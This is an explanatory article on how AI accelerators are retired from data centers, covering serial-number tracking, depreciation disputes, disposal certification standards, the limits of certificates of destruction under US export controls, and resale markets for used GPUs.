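# Decommissioning, disposal and certified destruction of AI accelerators

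## How an AI accelerator leaves a data center

An AI accelerator is a processor for training or running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Data center operators buy accelerators by the thousand, run them for some years and then decommission them, which means taking them out of service and out of the building. The operator may move a decommissioned accelerator to lighter work elsewhere in the company, sell it, or have it stripped for parts or shredded. Unless the accelerator stays in the company, an outside contractor usually handles it. These contractors work in IT asset disposition (ITAD), the business of collecting, wiping, reselling, dismantling and recycling retired computer equipment for its owner.

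The main worry in disposing of an office laptop is the data on its disk, but with an accelerator the processor is a concern too. The US government restricts who may buy the most powerful accelerators, chiefly to keep them out of China, and a chip that an American operator retires in working order would still be useful to a buyer barred by those rules. People therefore disagree about how a chip's retirement should be handled and documented. Some accept signed certificates of destruction from certified contractors, some want inspectors to watch the destruction, and others would rather keep working chips in use. Judging between these positions requires some knowledge of the hardware and the route it takes out of the data center.

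### From die to server

People use "chip" and "GPU" (graphics processing unit, the family of processors that includes Nvidia's accelerators) for several different objects, and the terms are just as ambiguous in disposal paperwork. The die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. In an H100 it measures about 814 square millimeters and weighs a gram or two. The manufacturer mounts the die beside stacks of fast memory on a common base to form the package. The package sits on a small circuit board with its power circuitry. This assembly is the module, normally the smallest unit a data center technician can unplug and replace.

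In a typical AI server, eight accelerator modules plug into one large baseboard, which also holds the switch chips that pass data between them. The server maker adds ordinary processors, memory sticks, solid-state drives, network cards, fans and power supplies. An Nvidia DGX H100, the best-known server of this type, can cost more than $200,000 and draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to SK Tes' *AI Is Accelerating Data Center Refresh Cycles. ITAD Must Keep Pace* (2026), a disposal contractor's marketing article. Some accelerators instead come as cards for a standard slot, and in some newer rack-sized systems the maker solders several packages to one board, so there is no separate module to remove.

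The parts that people buy and replace have serial numbers. The server chassis has one, usually as a barcode on a label, and so do the baseboard and each module. Software can also read a module's number while the machine is running. Drives, memory sticks and network cards have their own. The bare die and the memory stacks usually carry no number that a worker at a sorting bench could look up in the owner's inventory. In practice, an owner who tracks "accelerators" is therefore tracking modules, and if someone removes the package from its board, the label stays with the board.

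### One server's way out

Suppose an operator decides to retire one eight-accelerator server. Before anyone unplugs it, somebody should establish who owns it and who else has rights over it. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing center, explains in ITPro's *The long goodnight* that the supplier of a big system normally holds the disposal rights, often in exchange for a lower purchase price. In other cases a leasing company owns the machine. A lender may also have a claim on it. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to xAI, the developer of the Grok models, that allows the lenders to take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until the company has repaid them. An operator with such a contract may not be free to sell or shred a server on its own.

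Next the operator's engineers move the running jobs elsewhere, disconnect the server from the network and mark it as retired in the asset database. They are then supposed to take inventory. SK Tes says that many of its customers work from incomplete asset inventories and outdated documentation. It sells services to fix this problem, but the claim is plausible because a server's contents change during its life. McNulty puts the failure rate of data center GPUs at roughly 9 percent a year and traces the number to Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, which works out to about 9 percent a year. A GPU that interrupts a job has not always failed permanently, but if half of these faults led to a replacement, an eight-accelerator server would have received about two new modules after five years.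 Unless someone updated the database each time, its serial numbers no longer match the modules in the server. Most of the removed modules will have gone back to the manufacturer under warranty, without passing through the operator's disposal contractor.

The next step is sanitization, which means making the data on a device unrecoverable by erasing it or destroying the device. An accelerator's own memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the work centers on the drives and any settings and passwords left in the small chips that hold firmware. Some owners have the drives shredded on site. The technician or the erasure software logs each drive's serial number and the result. The drives therefore get the most careful paperwork in the whole sequence, and an owner can easily end up with a record for every drive and one for the server that held them, but none for the eight accelerator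 modules.

Technicians then unbolt the server and load it for transport. At the dock, the operator's staff and the contractor's driver sign a handover document, which transfers custody to the contractor. Careful parties list the server serial numbers in this document, but others record only the number of pallets. Depending on the contract, ownership may pass at the dock, on arrival, or only when the contractor finds a buyer, in which case the operator and contractor split the proceeds. The contractor may therefore hold accelerators it does not own for days or months.

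At the contractor's plant, workers check the delivery against the handover list, and testing and sorting begin. Linda Li, chief strategy officer of the Hong Kong company behind the contractor Re-Teck, told the trade publication Resource Recycling in March 2026 that machine-vision systems now recognize a device's model, configuration and cosmetic grade in seconds. Someone still has to scan the serial number to identify the individual device. Li also said that owners increasingly ask for serial-level tracking of retired hardware, which implies that many did not have it before.

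What happens next depends on the contractor's test results and the market. A working server of a recent model may be sold whole. If the parts would bring more separately, technicians remove the modules, processors, memory sticks and drives and sell them individually. Keeping track of them then requires splitting the server's record into several dozen, one for each part and its next holder. Boards that fail testing, or that the owner has ordered destroyed, go to a shredder run by the contractor or by a downstream vendor (any firm to which a contractor passes equipment or scrap). The fragments go on to a smelter, which recovers copper, gold and other metals and pays by weight and by the metal content of a sample. At some point after the serial numbers are scanned and before the scrap reaches the smelter, the paperwork switches from serial numbers to kilograms, and firms further downstream cannot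 recover the serial numbers.

Contractors say they prefer the more profitable end of this range. Li called shredding "a last resort". The server maker HPE, which buys back and processes used equipment at plants in Scotland and Massachusetts, told ITPro that it repurposes about 83 percent of the items it processes and sends the rest to recycling. A manager at the Scottish plant reported resale rates of 90 and 98 percent for two supercomputers processed there. In HPE's own figures, an item can be a laptop or a single component, and about half of the items are workplace technology, so 83 percent can't be taken as the share of accelerators that find a second user. Still, the figures make it plausible that shredding is the exception for working data center hardware.

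Some retired hardware stays at the data center for a while. At a 2026 industry meeting, covered in Vincent's *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (2026), Li argued that operators need to plan a machine's next use before they first install it, or they end up holding valuable equipment that sits idle. Li's company sells that planning, but storerooms of switched-off accelerators do exist, and they complicate record keeping because the chips are no longer in use yet don't appear in anyone's disposal figures.

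### When operators retire accelerators

Published figures for an accelerator's age when it leaves a data center range from under a year to eight years, largely because they measure different things. Time in first use is how long the chip does the job the operator bought it for. Accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the chip's cost in the books. Physical life is how long the chip would keep working if kept powered and cooled.

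Vendors' "refresh" figures don't distinguish between buying new accelerators, moving the old ones to other work, and disposing of them. SK Tes writes that companies now refresh GPU-dense servers "in as little as 10 to 18 months", against four to six years for traditional equipment. Intervals of 18 to 36 months are also common in the trade's marketing. SK Tes gives no data for its figure, which "as little as" marks as the fast extreme, and doesn't say where the old servers went. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told ITPro that the hyperscalers (the handful of companies with the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) replace their accelerators as soon as a new generation appears, but "they don't throw it away". The old chips move to another part of the organization, where they may go on serving customers. If that is right, an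 accelerator can be replaced in its first role after 18 months but stay in the building for six years, and a disposal vendor who quotes the shorter interval is describing purchases more than disposals.

Here is what the various figures would mean for an accelerator that went into service in January 2023.

| Figure | What it measures | When the chip reaches that age |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 18 months (SK Tes) | Fastest refresh, by a vendor's account | November 2023 to July 2024 |
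| 3 to 5 years (Li, in Resource Recycling) | Usual replacement of hyperscalers' core servers | 2026 to 2028 |
| 5 to 6 years (Amazon, Meta, Alphabet) | Accounting life | 2028 to 2029 |
| 7 to 8 years (Google's oldest TPUs) | Actual use, by an analyst's account | 2030 to 2031 |

The US Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer, which used more than 27,000 Nvidia V100 accelerators, ran for almost six and a half years, from June 2018 to November 2024. But a national laboratory has less reason than a cloud company to upgrade to each new generation.

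Companies report the accounting lives of their servers in annual filings. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 give a period of generally six years for servers and network equipment, starting when the equipment is ready for use, so months spent waiting for a building do not count. Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly AI, in its own *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Around the same time, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, according to Cooper (2026) in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Microsoft's 2026 extension from 15 to 25 years applies to data center and office buildings, not to the servers inside, as CFO Dive reported.

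The useful lives that companies assign to their chips are controversial because they affect reported profits. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to its owner's reported expenses over a four-year life, but $5,000 a year over an eight-year life (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). In late 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 US housing collapse, accused the large technology companies of overstating their chips' useful lives. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

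Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro answered that old chips stay useful, Ma (2025) reported in *What happens to old AI chips?*. They said that better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than at its launch, and that inference (running a finished model to answer queries) often does not need the latest hardware. They also wrote that Google was still running TPUs seven to eight years old at full load. Their remaining argument was demand from China, including its black market, so their defense of American balance sheets relies partly on demand from buyers who are barred from buying the chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument about software in November 2026.

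Cooper defends the companies on different grounds. Accounting rules define useful life as the period for which the company expects to use the asset, so two companies can assign different lives to the same chip and both be right. A company that plans to sell early must also subtract the expected sale price before it spreads the cost. If the owner of the $40,000 chip expects to sell it for $16,000 after three years, the yearly charge is $8,000. If the owner expects to run it for six years until it is worthless, the yearly charge is about $6,700. Halving the life therefore raises the yearly charge by only a fifth. A company that overestimates the useful life will eventually have to correct the estimate, as Amazon did when it booked about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

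That charge is probably the best evidence about disposal in the dispute, because it records a decision to retire machines ahead of schedule. The rest of the dispute provides less evidence about when chips leave than both sides tend to assume. Rajgopal argues against both sides that old chips still running does not prove the accounting is right, and that quick replacement does not prove the old chips have lost their value.

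A company's accounts are no substitute for a record of where its chips are. Cooper notes that US rules do not require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, so its ledger may have no entry for the accelerators. If the company assumed no resale value, a server's book value is zero at the end of its accounting life. The company then has no loss to report if the server disappears from a storeroom.

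### How much hardware is coming

Li expects the first real wave of GPU-dense servers to be decommissioned in staggered batches between 2026 and 2029, because the large purchases began in 2022. A later article in Resource Recycling puts most of the decommissioning at around 2029 to 2031. Purchases have kept growing. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, Microsoft alone had $41 billion of capital spending, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two-thirds of that, about $27 billion, went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, and somebody will have to dispose of nearly all of them within a decade.

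The best-known research estimate comes from *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper in Nature Computational Science by Peng Wang and colleagues. They modeled the computing power that large language models would need under several growth scenarios, converted it into equipment, and estimated a total of 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030. They calculated that reuse and better recycling could cut the total by 16 to 86 percent. For comparison, the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste of all kinds in 2022 alone, according to a United Nations figure cited by ITPro.

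Tonnage is a poor guide to the number of accelerators being retired. A DGX H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, of which its eight GPU dies make up perhaps 12 grams. Simply dividing the low estimate of 1.2 million tonnes by that server weight gives some nine million servers retired by 2030, with over 70 million accelerators, or about 370 clusters the size of xAI's near Memphis. That looks far too high. Either much of the tonnage is other equipment or the estimate assumed steep growth, and in both cases the figure cannot be used to estimate how many accelerators will come out of service.

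There seems to be no public count of retired accelerators for any year or any large operator. Outsiders mostly have to guess even how many are still running and how old they are. Rajgopal set out to reconstruct the age of Meta's fleet from public data, choosing Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have, but still had to rely on a spreadsheet of assumptions. Disposal contractors could count the accelerators that pass through their plants, but their published totals combine these with everything else they handle.

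### The custody record and how it can end

A custody record shows who has held a particular chip since it was manufactured. Most accelerators have no single document of this kind. Anyone trying to locate a module has to match its serial number across the manufacturer's shipping list, the operator's asset database, the handover document from the dock, the contractor's test log, and an invoice or certificate.

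The record of who holds a chip can end in three ways. The current holder can mark the chip as transferred, which ends that holder's part but is only as reliable as the entry the next holder makes. The holder can mark it as lost, which means it presumably still exists but nobody can find it. Or someone can mark it as destroyed, which closes the record because the chip no longer exists and nobody needs to look for it.

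Any of these entries can be wrong, but some errors do more harm than others. Marking a shredded chip as lost wastes time on a search, whereas nobody searches for a chip that is marked as destroyed but is on its way to a barred buyer. Suppose an operator bought 10,000 accelerators, of which it still runs 7,000, has sold 2,000 and has sent 1,000 to a contractor for shredding. The contractor shreds 950, and an employee secretly sells the other 50. If the record correctly lists those 50 as lost, an investigator knows how many are missing and can circulate their serial numbers among customs offices, resellers and repair shops. If it lists all 1,000 as destroyed, the totals still add up, and an auditor who checks them finds nothing wrong. A customs officer who finds one of the 50 and looks up its serial number may then suspect a forged label before suspecting that the chip was never destroyed.

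A false destruction record also casts doubt on other records once it is discovered. Marking 50 chips as lost casts no doubt on the other 950. But if a single chip marked as destroyed turns up in a working server abroad, all of that contractor's entries become suspect, and the number of accelerators that might still be running rises from zero to 1,000. By then, shredding has destroyed the evidence that could have shown that most of them were not.

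A contractor that loses a chip has a strong incentive to record it as destroyed, which is worse than reporting the loss. Admitting the loss would anger the customer and could lead to an insurance claim or, if the chip is under export controls, a government inquiry. A false record of destruction has no consequences for the contractor unless somebody checks it.

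## The case for relying on certified contractors and their certificates

Disposal contractors would say that outsiders check their records. A contractor usually needs a certification to win large customers, and it must regularly open its plant and files to auditors to keep that certification. If a destruction record proves false, the customer knows which firm signed it and can sue, and the standards body can suspend the firm. The industry argues that this system already exists and costs little, whereas governments would have to build any replacement from scratch.

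Cost is a strong argument for relying on contractors' certificates. Eight servers holding 64 accelerators cost $1.6 million new, at $200,000 each. If a worker needs a minute to find and scan each module's label, recording the whole lot takes about an hour. A contractor that can resell equipment often pays the owner for it, so the owner may not be charged separately for the paperwork. Sending an independent inspector to watch even one such lot being processed would cost more.

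Contractors also have a strong financial reason not to resell accelerators they were hired to destroy. Suppose used accelerators fetch $10,000 each. Secretly selling 50 of them would bring in $500,000 once, and a contractor caught doing it could lose its certification and most of its large customers. That is a bad trade for the firm's owners, but stealing the accelerators may still appeal to an employee, who would keep the money and could find another job. Customers therefore need assurance about the contractor's locks, staff and procedures as well as its intentions, and certification is supposed to provide it.

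### Five standards and who checks them

The standard that contractors cite most often is probably SP 800-88, a guide to sanitizing storage devices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It first appeared in 2006, according to Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure-software company Blancco, and NIST issued Revision 2 in September 2025. In the public draft of that revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define three methods:

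- **Clear** means overwriting the storage or resetting the device through its ordinary controls. This defeats someone with ordinary software.
- **Purge** means making the data unrecoverable even in a state-of-the-art laboratory, while leaving the device potentially usable. If a drive encrypts everything it stores, for example, erasing the key purges it in a fraction of a second.
- **Destroy** means making the data equally unrecoverable in a way that also ends the device's use for storage.

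Under these definitions, purging a device protects its data just as well as destroying the device does. The draft gives cost, environmental concerns and the wish to reuse equipment as reasons to purge.

NIST does not certify contractors against SP 800-88. The guide is for federal agencies, and private companies use it voluntarily, so "NIST compliant" on a contractor's website is the contractor's own description. That description has also become vaguer. According to the notice announcing the final text, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Revision 2 drops most details of technique and recommends following IEEE 2883, specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA), or a standard the organization itself approves. IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives techniques for each type of storage, such as magnetic disks and flash memory.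 It is also a technical document that contractors can follow without an audit. Vibrant's *Are you NIST 800-88 compliant is now the wrong question*, a vendor's article, advises customers to ask which technique standard a contractor follows, because "We follow NIST" no longer identifies one.

The other three standards do involve audits. The trade association i-SIGMA runs NAID AAA, a certification for firms that destroy data. Its auditors look at how a firm screens its staff, secures its premises and destroys the data, and some visits are unannounced.

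R2v3 covers the wider business of reusing and recycling electronics. The nonprofit SERI owns the standard, and independent certification companies audit each plant against it. According to SERI's *Summary of R2v3 Requirements* (2021), a plant must consider reuse before recycling, run an environmental, health and safety management system, and prove that its imports and exports are legal. It must also record the streams of equipment entering, moving through and leaving the building, and have a plan for handling certain risky materials. These include circuit boards, so the plan covers a scrapped accelerator module, but only because of the board's materials.

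Every R2v3 plant has to meet these core rules, but other rules apply only to particular kinds of work. Appendix B, for example, adds tighter security and a record for each device at plants that offer advanced data sanitization. A customer who wants those controls has to check that the plant's certificate lists Appendix B. Plants that test and repair equipment must process it within a year of receiving it, so they can leave an untested accelerator on a shelf for months without breaking any rule.

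R2v3 auditors must watch live operations and copy certain records into their reports. They must treat some failures as major, including leaving a downstream vendor off the plant's flowchart. SERI reviews audit files, sits in on some audits and makes its own spot inspections. It also allows one routine audit in each certification cycle to be done remotely.

The rules on downstream vendors are stricter than an outsider might expect, but they have gaps. SERI's *R2 Guidance & Knowledge Base* lets a plant either track its controlled scrap to final disposition or stop at the first R2v3 plant in the chain and register its own part of the chain with SERI. It can stop there because auditors have already examined that next plant. SERI's *Data Sanitization Audits for Downstream Vendors* requires a yearly independent audit of any vendor without R2 certification that sanitizes data, unless the vendor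 does so by smelting or incineration. The exception makes sense for data, which does not survive a furnace, but it means that these audits can skip the smelter, where most shredded accelerators end up.

e-Stewards asks for more. The Basel Action Network, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dumping of toxic waste in poorer countries, started the program in 2009. Under Basel Action Network's *The e-Stewards Standard for Ethical and Responsible Reuse, Recycling, and Disposition* (2022), a company must certify all of its electronics recycling plants in a country, so it can't show auditors one model plant and run the others differently. It must also hold NAID AAA and one of two certifications for environmental management, ISO 14001 or the recycling industry's own RIOS. In 2024 e-Stewards (2024) proposed wording to make explicit that a firm counts as certified only after it has obtained NAID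 certification, passed both stages of the audit and signed a license.

The Basel Action Network also makes random unannounced inspections and uses GPS trackers to follow equipment. The trackers are probably the best argument for the certified system, because they show where equipment went regardless of the paperwork. To run the same test on AI hardware, an inspector would have to give up a valuable accelerator or build a convincing dummy.

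| Standard | Data | Pollution | Downstream vendors | Serial-level tracking | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-88 Rev. 2 | Main subject | Outside its scope | Advice on keeping control of storage devices | Serial number on the certificate for each storage device | Outside its scope |
| IEEE 2883 | Main subject | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Suggests proof of sanitization | Outside its scope |
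| NAID AAA | Main subject | Outside its purpose | Concerned with who handles data | Concerned with items that hold data | Outside its purpose |
| R2v3 | Core rules, with stricter ones in Appendix B | Management system and a plan for risky materials | Checks to final disposition or the first R2v3 plant | Per device under Appendix B, otherwise largely by stream | Plant must prove they are legal |
| e-Stewards 4.1 | Through NAID AAA | ISO 14001 or RIOS, and limits on dumping | Checks to final disposition | Clause on identifying each item, in the part on reuse | No toxic waste from developed to developing countries |

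These standards mention serial numbers mainly for devices that hold data and devices that will be reused. An accelerator module sent for shredding may be neither, so a certified plant can plausibly record it as part of a pallet of circuit boards.

The export rules in these standards were written for waste and are loosest for working equipment, whereas US chip controls restrict working accelerators and mostly don't cover their fragments. EPA's *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste* confirms that American hazardous-waste export rules don't apply to non-hazardous electronic scrap. SERI's *Specialty Process Requirements* explains that once a plant has tested a device and shown that it works, the device can "move freely around the world" as used electronics rather than waste. R2v3 requires exports to be legal, which in principle includes following chip controls, so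 a certified plant that shipped H100s to China without a license would break the standard. But an auditor trained in waste and worker safety might not notice.

### A certificate for 64 accelerators

Here is an invented certificate for the lot of 64. Its fields mostly follow the final version of SP 800-88 Revision 2, as listed in *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, a page by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. The quantity, weight and destination are fields a contractor might add.

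| Line on the certificate | What it proves | What it only asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's name and R2v3 certificate number | Which firm the owner can hold responsible | That the work took place at the certified plant |
| 64 Nvidia H100 modules, 128 kg | Nothing alone, though a signed handover document can support the count | That every module was complete, with its package attached |
| Serial numbers on attached list | That somebody had the numbers | That somebody read each number from a module about to go into the shredder |
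| Method: destroy. Technique: shred | Nothing | That all 64 dies went through the machine |
| March 17, 2026, Plant 2 | Nothing alone, though security video could confirm it | When and where the shredding took place |
| Verified by visual inspection | Nothing | That someone looked at the fragments and that they came from these modules |
| Destination: copper smelter | Nothing alone, though the smelter's receipt can confirm a weight | That the smelter's load included these fragments |
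| In accordance with NIST SP 800-88 Rev. 2 | Nothing, because NIST does not check | That the contractor followed the guide |
| Name, title and signature | Who made the statement | That the signer saw the destruction |

Everything in the right-hand column is probably true on an ordinary day, but the certificate would look the same if something had gone wrong.

A contractor can copy even the serial numbers, seemingly the firmest part of a certificate, without scanning anything, because the owner often sends an inventory with the shipment. The owner can partly fix this at no cost by withholding the list and comparing it with the contractor's afterwards. A match is then good evidence that 64 modules reached the plant, but a worker could still scan all 64 on arrival and take four home before the shredder starts. Checking the weight doesn't help much. At two kilograms a module, the lot would be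 8 kilograms light, or about 6 percent, and the worker could make up the difference with four worthless boards of similar size.

Certificates of erasure depend less on manual entry than certificates of destruction, because erasure software reads a drive's details from the drive itself and fills in most of the form. An ordinary shredder produces no comparable record of what went into it, and BitRaser points out that somebody must enter all the details when a drive is destroyed. BitRaser sells erasure software, but SERI takes a similar view of erasure records. Its R2v3 standard requires records made by the wiping software because manual processing is prone to error and falsification.

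The word "destroy" can also mislead, because SP 800-88 defines it by what happens to stored data. Suppose a contractor pried the small firmware chip off each module and crushed it. That chip is the only storage on the module that keeps its contents without power, so on a literal reading of the standard, the contractor could enter "destroy" on the certificate while 64 working dies and their memory remained intact. To run the modules again, a buyer would need replacement firmware chips and someone able to program and solder them.

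A certificate also covers only the equipment that arrives. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if tracking breaks down before equipment reaches the sanitization site, the records show only that particular items were sanitized, not whether the organization is sanitizing everything it should. If an owner retires 70 modules but ships only 64, the certificate for those 64 can be flawless even though six are missing.

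The certificate's legal value to the owner depends on which law applies. Under the contract, the owner relies on the certificate, so a false one can give the owner a claim against the contractor, often up to a cap. Under data protection law, it is evidence that the owner took care. BitRaser, as a seller, calls it a "pivotal document" in lawsuits over data breaches, but US rules do give weight to this kind of care. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on disposing of consumer reports counts hiring a disposal company after due diligence as a reasonable measure. Its examples of due diligence include reviewing an independent audit of the company and requiring that a recognized trade association certify it.

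The owner keeps its legal duties even when it has a contractor's certificate. US regulators fined Morgan Stanley after a firm it had hired resold disks that still held customer data. Under the Superfund law, a company that arranged for the disposal of hazardous substances may have to help pay for the site's cleanup, even if it holds certificates. Handing modules to an American contractor in the United States is not normally an export, so export law mostly applies later. If the contractor then ships them abroad illegally, the certificate helps the owner show that it did not know.

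Much of this protection does little for the 64 accelerators. If the modules hold no personal data, the data laws hardly apply, and the certificate's main everyday use is to let the accountants take the modules off the books. If the contractor secretly sold them, the owner could sue for breach of contract but might struggle to show a loss, having already written off the modules and perhaps paid to have them shredded. The harm would fall on whoever wanted to keep computing power from barred buyers, chiefly the US government, which is not a party to the contract. So the threat of a lawsuit does much to keep contractors honest about disks, but a good deal less for accelerators.

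### What data an accelerator keeps

A running H100 holds the model's weights and users' queries in memory stacked beside its die, 80 gigabytes in the common version. This memory is volatile. Its contents fade within seconds or minutes at room temperature once the power is off, so nothing readable is left by the time the module reaches the loading dock. The small working memories on the die are also volatile. Chandramouli and Hibbard count volatile memory as a storage medium but advise most organizations to concentrate on non-volatile storage.

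Accelerators have some non-volatile storage too. A flash chip holds the firmware that starts the processor. On Nvidia's data center GPUs, a small store called the InfoROM holds the serial number, configuration settings and a history of memory errors. The server's management controllers have their own storage, which can hold network addresses, passwords and event logs. The manufacturer also sets some values permanently in the die. None of these places normally contains model weights or customer data. A technician can reset the controllers and rewrite the firmware, which also protects the next owner from anything a previous user planted there.

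An owner who wants more certainty can ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which identifies which of a product's memories may keep sensitive data. SERI's *Identifying Data Storage Devices [Core 6(a)(3)]* tells plants not to rely solely on the manufacturer's information, because storage can differ between versions of the same model. That advice is general, but it fits accelerators because they come in several forms.

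Data security therefore seldom requires shredding an accelerator. Software can't reset a module that no longer powers on, but removing and destroying its flash chip would get rid of the data. Owners of classified systems, however, must follow stricter rules. Some companies may have everything from a sensitive room destroyed because that is simpler than arguing about each part, and a company that designs its own accelerators may shred them to keep the design from competitors.

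Proving that a module contains no data can make the chips harder to track. R2v3 requires plants to secure and track items that contain data, so a plant has less reason to watch a module once its owner has shown that it contains none. The plant can then move the module from a locked cage to an ordinary shelf, even though it may be worth more than every drive in the cage.

### Adding serial numbers by contract

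The five standards are designed to protect data, workers and the environment, not to account for computing power. A plant can do all of that well without knowing how many accelerators it has handled. If a plant entered the 64 modules as 128 kilograms of circuit boards, an R2v3 auditor might find nothing wrong, because the entry would comply with R2v3.

Contractors can fairly reply that the customer can ask for more. The contract could require the contractor to track each module and scan it at the owner's dock, on arrival at the plant and just before shredding. At a minute per scan, scanning 64 modules three times would take a little over three hours. The contract could also require the contractor to handle every module as if it held data, which would bring in the per-device records that plants certified to Appendix B already keep. It could impose the same duties on any downstream vendor that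 receives whole modules. A fixed payment for each missing module would avoid the difficulty of proving a loss, unless a court struck it down as a penalty.

Little of this would be new to the trade, given the growing demand for serial-level tracking that Li described. Vibrant tells customers to expect each device's serial number, sanitization method, technician and sanitization date, with the pickup date listed separately. It does not accept a line such as "1 pallet, 40 assets" as evidence.

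It is hard to tell how far anyone has done this for accelerators, because no operator or contractor seems to have published a disposal report that accounts for accelerator modules by serial number. Private reports may well exist, since a large cloud company has good reasons to know where its hardware went and few to tell the public.

Contracts that require contractors to report each accelerator by serial number would catch careless losses and make theft harder, and this reporting could start next month. But it depends on the owner wanting to know what happened to the hardware. A bankrupt operator's creditors may care only about the sale price, and an owner selling to barred buyers will not ask for a report that would expose it. Even an honest owner would normally keep the report in its own files, where a customs officer checking a suspicious module could not look it up.

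## The case for reselling retired accelerators instead of destroying them

Some people think a working accelerator should not be shredded at all, even if its destruction is better certified. They point out that someone will pay for the chip and that shredding it wastes most of the effort of making it.

Customers keep renting old accelerators, which shows that the chips are still useful. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (August 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip. When an earlier contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rebooked them at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave borrows against its GPUs, so it has good reason to publicize such deals, but a customer that commits to an A100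 until 2029 evidently expects to use it.

Recycling a chip recovers some of its metals but little else. The silicon ends up in the smelter's slag, and the energy used to make the chip is lost. Manufacturing is also a growing part of the industry's footprint. Google's supply-chain emissions rose 25 percent in its latest annual figures while its operational emissions fell, the trade news site PPC Land reports.

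The environmental argument is weaker for a chip that runs around the clock. A DGX H100 drawing its full 10.2 kilowatts all year uses about 89 megawatt-hours. If a newer server could do the same work on a third of the electricity, keeping the old one would use about 60 megawatt-hours a year more, which would probably soon exceed the energy saved by not building a replacement. When accelerators are scarce, as they were in 2026, many buyers want old ones in addition to new ones, so reuse doesn't reduce the number of new chips made. Reuse helps the environment most when the chip does light work or the buyer would otherwise have bought a new one.

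### What the hyperscalers report

The largest owners of accelerators say they reuse most of their retired hardware. Microsoft runs seven Circular Centers, which test decommissioned servers and parts and send them on for reuse, resale, donation or recycling. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) gives a reuse and recycling rate of 92 percent for servers and components in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Microsoft's 90 percent target applies "across all cloud hardware", according to *Circularity in Action* (2025), so the 92 percent figure should include accelerators.

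But the total provides almost no information about them because it combines reuse with recycling. An accelerator that Microsoft resells and one that it shreds for copper both count as successes. It's also possible that no outsider has checked the total. Deloitte & Touche reviewed part of the company's environmental data, but Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the waste figures in that part as operational waste, packaging and single-use plastics, with no mention of servers.

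From what is known, many of the reused parts seem fairly ordinary. Microsoft reused more than 3.2 million components in 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). The magazine reports that some of the company's old servers go to schools for skills training, and used memory goes into electronic toys and gaming systems in Asia. Microsoft also tests and recertifies old parts that suppliers no longer sell, to use as spares in its own data centers.

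Google publishes counts instead of a percentage. *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026) reports that Google removed more than 7.5 million components from decommissioned data center hardware in 2025 and resold 2.6 million. Google offers parts to its own builders and repair teams first and sells what they don't need. Google says it removed about 8.8 million components in 2024, including more than 3 million hard drives. At least a third of that year's components were therefore not accelerators, and Google gives no separate number for accelerators.

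A reuse rate based on the number of parts can hide what happens to accelerators. Suppose a server has 60 reusable parts, eight of which are accelerator modules. An operator that shreds all eight and reuses the rest can report a reuse rate of 87 percent, although it has destroyed nearly all of the server's computing power. Amazon and Meta also reuse and resell server parts, but neither seems to publish a figure for accelerators.

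Even less is public about how these companies retire the chips they design themselves, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google has mostly rented out its TPUs instead of selling them, and a used one depends on boards, network links and software that few outsiders have. With no open resale market, a TPU that Google no longer wants will probably become spare parts or scrap. These chips should be easier to account for than Nvidia's, because one company orders, runs and retires them, and a used TPU offered by an outside seller would immediately look suspicious.

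### Lawful ways to sell a used accelerator

Nvidia's chips have an open market. In October 2026 Core 4 Solutions, a hardware reseller in Minnesota, listed a decommissioned cluster of 9,600 A100s in 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The seller supplied the specifications, and nobody had audited them. Hunt (2026) warned in *Core 4 Solutions Lists $59.7 Million Ebay Core 4 Solutions Ai Cluster* that a buyer would need to verify the serial numbers and count the GPUs before paying. Press accounts don't name the cluster's previous owner or mention any check on the buyer beyond eBay's usual process.

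Compute Exchange, a marketplace for rented computing power, began handling used H100s and A100s in July. Buyers submit requests, and the company matches them with "qualified suppliers" and helps with logistics and the transaction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands. The launch coverage doesn't mention any similar qualification for buyers or any record of individual chips.

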